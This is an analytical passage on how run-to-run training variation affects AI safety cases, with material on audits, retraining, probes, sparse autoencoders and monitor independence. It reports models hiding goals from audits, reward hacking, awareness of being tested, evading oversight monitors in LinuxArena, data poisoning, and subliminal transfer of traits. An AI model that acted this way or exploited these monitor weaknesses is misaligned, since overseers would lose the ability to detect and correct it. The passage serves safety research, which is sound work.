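Even an inability argument depends on how training varies. Testers fine-tune the model on stand-ins for dangerous tasks and show that it still fails. They assume that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has, but each attempt is a training run that can fail by chance. If fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability in 30% of runs, a single attempt misses it 70% of the time, and three attempts all miss it 34% of the time. Fine-tuning with several seeds would therefore strengthen the argument, even though the developer will release only one model.

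| Part of the case | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A limit on the yearly chance of a disaster | Neither the weights nor the recipe |
| Evidence about behaviour | The share of failures the model admits | The released weights |
| Evidence about abilities | Failure at dangerous tasks after fine-tuning | The released weights, and the reliability of the fine-tuning recipe |
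| Evidence about monitoring | The share of staged attacks a monitor catches | The monitor and the model together |
| Evidence about training | Experiments showing that a training method works | The recipe |

### Testing the weights that people will use

When a test measures a behaviour directly, a developer can rightly argue that variation between runs is irrelevant to a release. Users get one set of weights, and the developer has tested those weights. If a model admits 80% of its failures across thousands of realistic attempts, it makes no difference to users that another run might have admitted 30%.

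The objection is weaker when a test can miss the problem. Suppose a share b of a recipe's runs produce a dangerous model, and an audit passes every safe model but also misses a share m of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

bm / (bm + 1 − b)

If an audit passes every safe model but misses 20% of dangerous ones, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 0.2% when 1% of training runs produce dangerous models, 2.2% when 10% do, and 7.9% when 30% do. Doctors likewise trust a negative test less when the patient is from a high-risk group. Other runs matter, even if nobody uses the models they produce, because they are evidence of how often training produces a dangerous model.

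The same reasoning applies to discarded runs. Suppose a model fails the audit, and the developer repeats the recipe with new seeds until a model passes. The passing model deserves less confidence than one from a recipe with no known failures, because the failed run suggests that b is high. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many runs the developer discarded, and why.

Feakins and colleagues make a different criticism of AI safety cases. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They want developers to start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

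This is a good reason to include evidence about the recipe, but that evidence supports a conclusion about a particular model only if the recipe gives consistent results. Engineers know how much two engines built to the same design can differ, but for most training recipes, nobody has measured how much the resulting models differ. The runs by Feng and colleagues show that the differences can be large.

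### Evidence from earlier snapshots

Developers collect some of their evidence before the weights are final. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have different safeguards, describes tests on several snapshots saved during training. Anthropic bases its final judgement on the release candidate and on the trend across snapshots. The card's results come from the final version unless otherwise specified.

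A major exception is the testing of whether the model can help with biological and chemical weapons. Experts mostly used a "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Refusals would have hidden some of what the model can do. Anthropic describes this snapshot as representative, but it was saved earlier than the released model and had different post-training.

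Applying this evidence to the released model is fairly reasonable for broad knowledge, which further training is unlikely to change much, but less so for judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist, partly because it had few original ideas, made overly optimistic plans and rarely challenged the user's assumptions. The company suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version, so it modestly lowered its confidence. It kept its conclusion because it saw similar weaknesses in the released model.

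Testers could instead fine-tune the final weights to remove the refusals. This would avoid relying on an earlier snapshot but would add another training run, which might change the model's behavior in other ways.

Early evidence about honesty or other habits can become outdated much faster. In Feng and colleagues' tests, runs that shared their first half could still end with very different rates of admitting failure. A trend across snapshots can show how a behaviour is changing within one run, but not how differently the rest of that run might have gone.

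### Evidence from related models

A developer may also argue that a model is safe because a more capable one is. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, reviews an argument of this kind. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. It inferred that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of Anthropic's less capable models posed more than a very low risk of automating research.

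This inference is reasonable for a job that requires many skills, because a generally weaker model is unlikely to be better at all of them. It is riskier for a single narrow skill. Zhao and colleagues found that, depending on the seed, a small model sometimes learned a task that a larger one failed to learn.

Developers need to test a model's behaviour separately from its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The second finding is essential because a model can be both less capable and less honest than its predecessor.

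In a February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic made a claim about its recipe as well as about the model. The company argued that any model it trained with its current practices in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. It gave three main reasons:

- People had used its earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work, without seeing warning signs of such goals.
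- Its reinforcement learning tasks were too narrow to reward a model much for seeking power.
- When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to the normal process did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment.

The record of earlier models is useful but limited, because each model came from a somewhat different recipe rather than a repeated run of the same one. Even if ten runs of a single recipe all came out clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs would still be 26%. The deliberate attempts used weaker models than Opus 4.6, and there were too few of them to rule out an outcome that occurs by chance in one run in a hundred.

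Anthropic also reported an audit of Opus 4.6 that found no dangerous goals, and argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit. In the formula for a model that passes, the claim about training lowers b, and the claim about hiding lowers m. Anthropic acknowledged that experience with earlier models helps only if the new model is similar to them, and that someone could still sabotage training by poisoning the data.

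Developers can also apply the results of experiments on a training method to a new model. Anthropic used inoculation prompting in its highest-risk training settings to limit the harm from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Earlier experiments supported this choice, but a method that works on average can still fail in a particular run, so measurements of Opus 4.6 itself are better evidence about that model. Its rate of reward hacking was not significantly higher than in earlier models, apart from a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when it operated a computer through the screen.

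### Retraining a model after approval

Safety evidence is hardest to reuse when a developer replaces an approved model. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is the wide use of any newly fine-tuned model, even inside the company, without a new alignment audit, because small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change behaviour.

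The only exception is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that the company does not expect to affect alignment. The case also needs review if a new model has at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as its predecessor.

Anthropic applied these rules to three later models. Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 to need only a lightweight audit. The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 because both were more aware of being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable.

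A hypothetical example can show which evidence a developer must renew. An assistant's safety case requires it to admit at least 60% of its failures, and the approved model admitted 80%. The developer then corrects some wrongly labelled examples in the post-training data and repeats post-training from the same pretrained model. In this example, admission rates vary across runs as they did in the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

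1. **Check the scope.** The new run uses about as much fine-tuning compute as the old one, so the 5% exception does not apply and the model needs an audit.
2. **Discard the old behaviour score.** The best forecast for the new model is the recipe's average of 63%, not the old model's 80%. If the rates follow a bell curve, the new model has about a 44% chance of falling below the required 60%.
3. **Measure the behaviour again.** With 500 failed attempts, the developer can estimate the new model's rate to within about four percentage points.
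4. **Repeat the automated tests of ability.** If the results match, the developer can reasonably keep the findings of expensive expert testing, because the corrected labels are unlikely to have taught the model specialist knowledge.
5. **Test the monitors on the new model.** A monitor that caught the old model's bad actions may miss the new model's, especially if it reads the model's internal activity.
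6. **Keep what does not depend on the weights.** This includes the objective, the list of possible attacks, and the limits on who can use the system.
7. **Record the result even if the model fails.** A failed run is evidence about the recipe that reviewers need when they assess the next attempt.

The steps would be the same if the developer had changed only the seed and kept the same data. An exact replay of the original run would need none of them, because it would produce the weights that were already approved.

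Buhl and colleagues' example safety case sets a different limit, allowing extra training equal to 10% of pretraining compute before the developer must write a new case. If the hypothetical assistant's post-training took 4% of its pretraining compute, repeating it would be within this limit. But the limit is meant to allow for gains in ability, so it would be a poor guide to whether the new model is still honest.

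In its September 2026 card, Anthropic judged that most of the case in its August risk report still applied to a new model, Mythos 5.1, but that two points needed revision. The evidence from the alignment assessment was somewhat weaker, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than the earlier Mythos 5. The new model was also better at evading oversight in one test. This affects the claim that models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight. The commentary *making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies that claim as the August report's most important.

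### Modified models under the EU AI Act

European law also has to define when a modified model counts as a new one. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The retrained assistant would therefore count as the same model, even though its weights and behaviour could be quite different.

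The rules differ for other companies that modify a model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says they may become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest a threshold for the compute used in the modification, set at one third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick adds that their obligations then cover only the modification.

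Compute is a reasonable indicator of how much new ability training could add, but a poor indicator of how much behaviour will change. Schreiber and Goldstein produced emergent misalignment with 5,400 examples of insecure code. If each example had 1,000 tokens, they would total 5.4 million. DeepSeek-V4 was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, so a third of its pretraining compute corresponds to more than 10 trillion tokens, about two million times as many. The broader test of significant change could still cover such a case, but someone would have to measure the behaviour to know.

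### Whether a probe works on the next model

Some monitors read a model's activations instead of its text. A common kind is a probe, a simple formula that combines activations into a score. Anthropic's September card describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic to help block harmful cybersecurity requests. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block them.

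A probe fitted to one model can fail on another that computes the same function. Suppose a probe computes 2a₁ − a₂ from the activations of two neurons and raises an alarm above 4. If a dangerous request produces activations of 3 and 1, the score is 5. A second network with the two neurons swapped has identical outputs, but the same request produces activations of 1 and 3, so the score is −1 and the probe raises no alarm.

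If the probe misses an attack, the whole system misses it, because the second monitor checks only the conversations that the probe flags. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the system catches about 90%. If retraining lowers the probe's catch rate to 80%, the system catches only 76%, even though the second monitor is as good as before.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured how often individual neurons recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these had a clear function, such as making the model more or less certain about the next token.

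The low figure means that a monitor tied to particular neurons would usually not transfer to a separately pretrained model. The models may still have learned many of the same things, because they could spread the same information across different combinations of neurons.

Neurons that recur across models, called universal neurons, also tend to persist as a model trains. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at later ones. Disabling them clearly worsened the models' predictions. A probe based on such neurons may therefore keep working as a model is trained further, but most neurons are not universal.

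Researchers often look for patterns across many neurons with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. Ideally, people can understand what each feature means. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. In one comparison of autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds.

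The language model never changed, so this variation comes from the tool. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful description of the model's activity but not a complete list of what it uses. An older design of the tool was more consistent across seeds than a newer one called TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of how a text is written.

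Even the unstable features can reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders with different seeds can recover the same small region of a model's activity but divide it into different features. In the same way, a position on a map can be described by its distance east and north or by its distance north-east and north-west, and both descriptions cover the same plane though they share no direction. A monitor that uses the whole region of activity should therefore be more reliable than one that uses a single feature.

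Given these autoencoder results, it is risky to base a safety case on the absence of one named feature, such as a feature for deception, because an autoencoder trained with another seed might have found a related feature or split it into several. The results do not show how well a probe transfers between retrained models, so a developer would have to test the probe on the new weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

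Models that share a starting point can also influence each other through their outputs. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which did not mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession anyway, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns.

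The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in versions of Qwen and Gemma. Its cause is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

Whatever its cause, subliminal learning is a problem for safety cases that rely on screened training data, because reading every number sequence would not reveal the teacher's trait. Developers commonly train models on text from other models, and Anthropic's September card lists such text among Fable 5.1's training data. If an earlier model has an unwanted trait, a successor from the same starting point could acquire it from harmless-looking text the earlier model wrote. Developers therefore need to know which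 model wrote the data as well as what the data contain.

If a developer builds a monitor from the same pretrained model as the assistant and trains it on the assistant's outputs, the monitor might acquire some of the assistant's tendencies by the same route, which could weaken it. Using a different pretrained model should reduce this risk, since the effect depends on a shared starting point.

### How independent two monitors are

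Variation between runs can also be useful. If two monitors make different mistakes, one may catch what the other misses. Suppose each misses a share m of attacks and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic found that a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 caught 50% of synthetic attacks. Two such monitors would together miss 25% of attacks if their mistakes were independent, 37.5% if the correlation were 0.5, and 50% if they always made the same mistakes. A second monitor also adds false alarms, so the developer has to raise both monitors' thresholds for flagging or pay people to check more cases.

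Changing only the seed makes classifiers' errors only partly independent. In the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, each image classifier was wrong on about 8% of images, and two classifiers disagreed on about 8%. Even if exactly one of the two was wrong in every disagreement, both would have been wrong on about 4% of images, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second classifier was therefore right on at most about half of the images the first got wrong.

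Monitors for language models may share more or fewer mistakes than this. If their training data contain no examples of a certain attack, monitors trained with different seeds may all miss it. Changing the data, the pretrained model or the kind of monitor should help more than adding another seed. For instance, an activation probe and a text classifier use different information.

A second monitor also protects against a failed training run. If one run in five fails, as with Choi and colleagues' detector of false answers, two independent runs would both fail about 4% of the time. Testing each detector before use would catch such obvious failures with fewer resources, so the second monitor is mainly useful for mistakes that the tests miss.

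Anthropic's monitoring of employees' use of its coding tool offered little diversity in 2025, because the monitor usually ran on the same model as the agent doing the work. The company found that this monitor caught synthetic malicious actions about as well as one running on a weaker model. But similar catch rates do not show whether the two monitors miss the same attacks. The test also did not establish whether a model would recognise an attack it had designed itself.

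By September 2026, Anthropic had switched its main after-the-fact monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, a different model from the new Mythos 5.1. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can secretly complete harmful side tasks, Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer monitor in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. The earlier Mythos Preview evaded the older monitor in 15% of attempts under both conditions. The stronger monitor offset part of the new model's greater skill, but these figures apply only to those pairs of models, and retraining either model in a pair would require a new test.

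Diversity could also limit the damage from a flaw in the assistant itself. Clymer and colleagues recommend checking whether the copies of a model in use could cause harm together. Copies with identical weights share every flaw, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on all. Using models from several training runs might prevent some of these shared failures, but the developer would need to test each model's behaviour separately.
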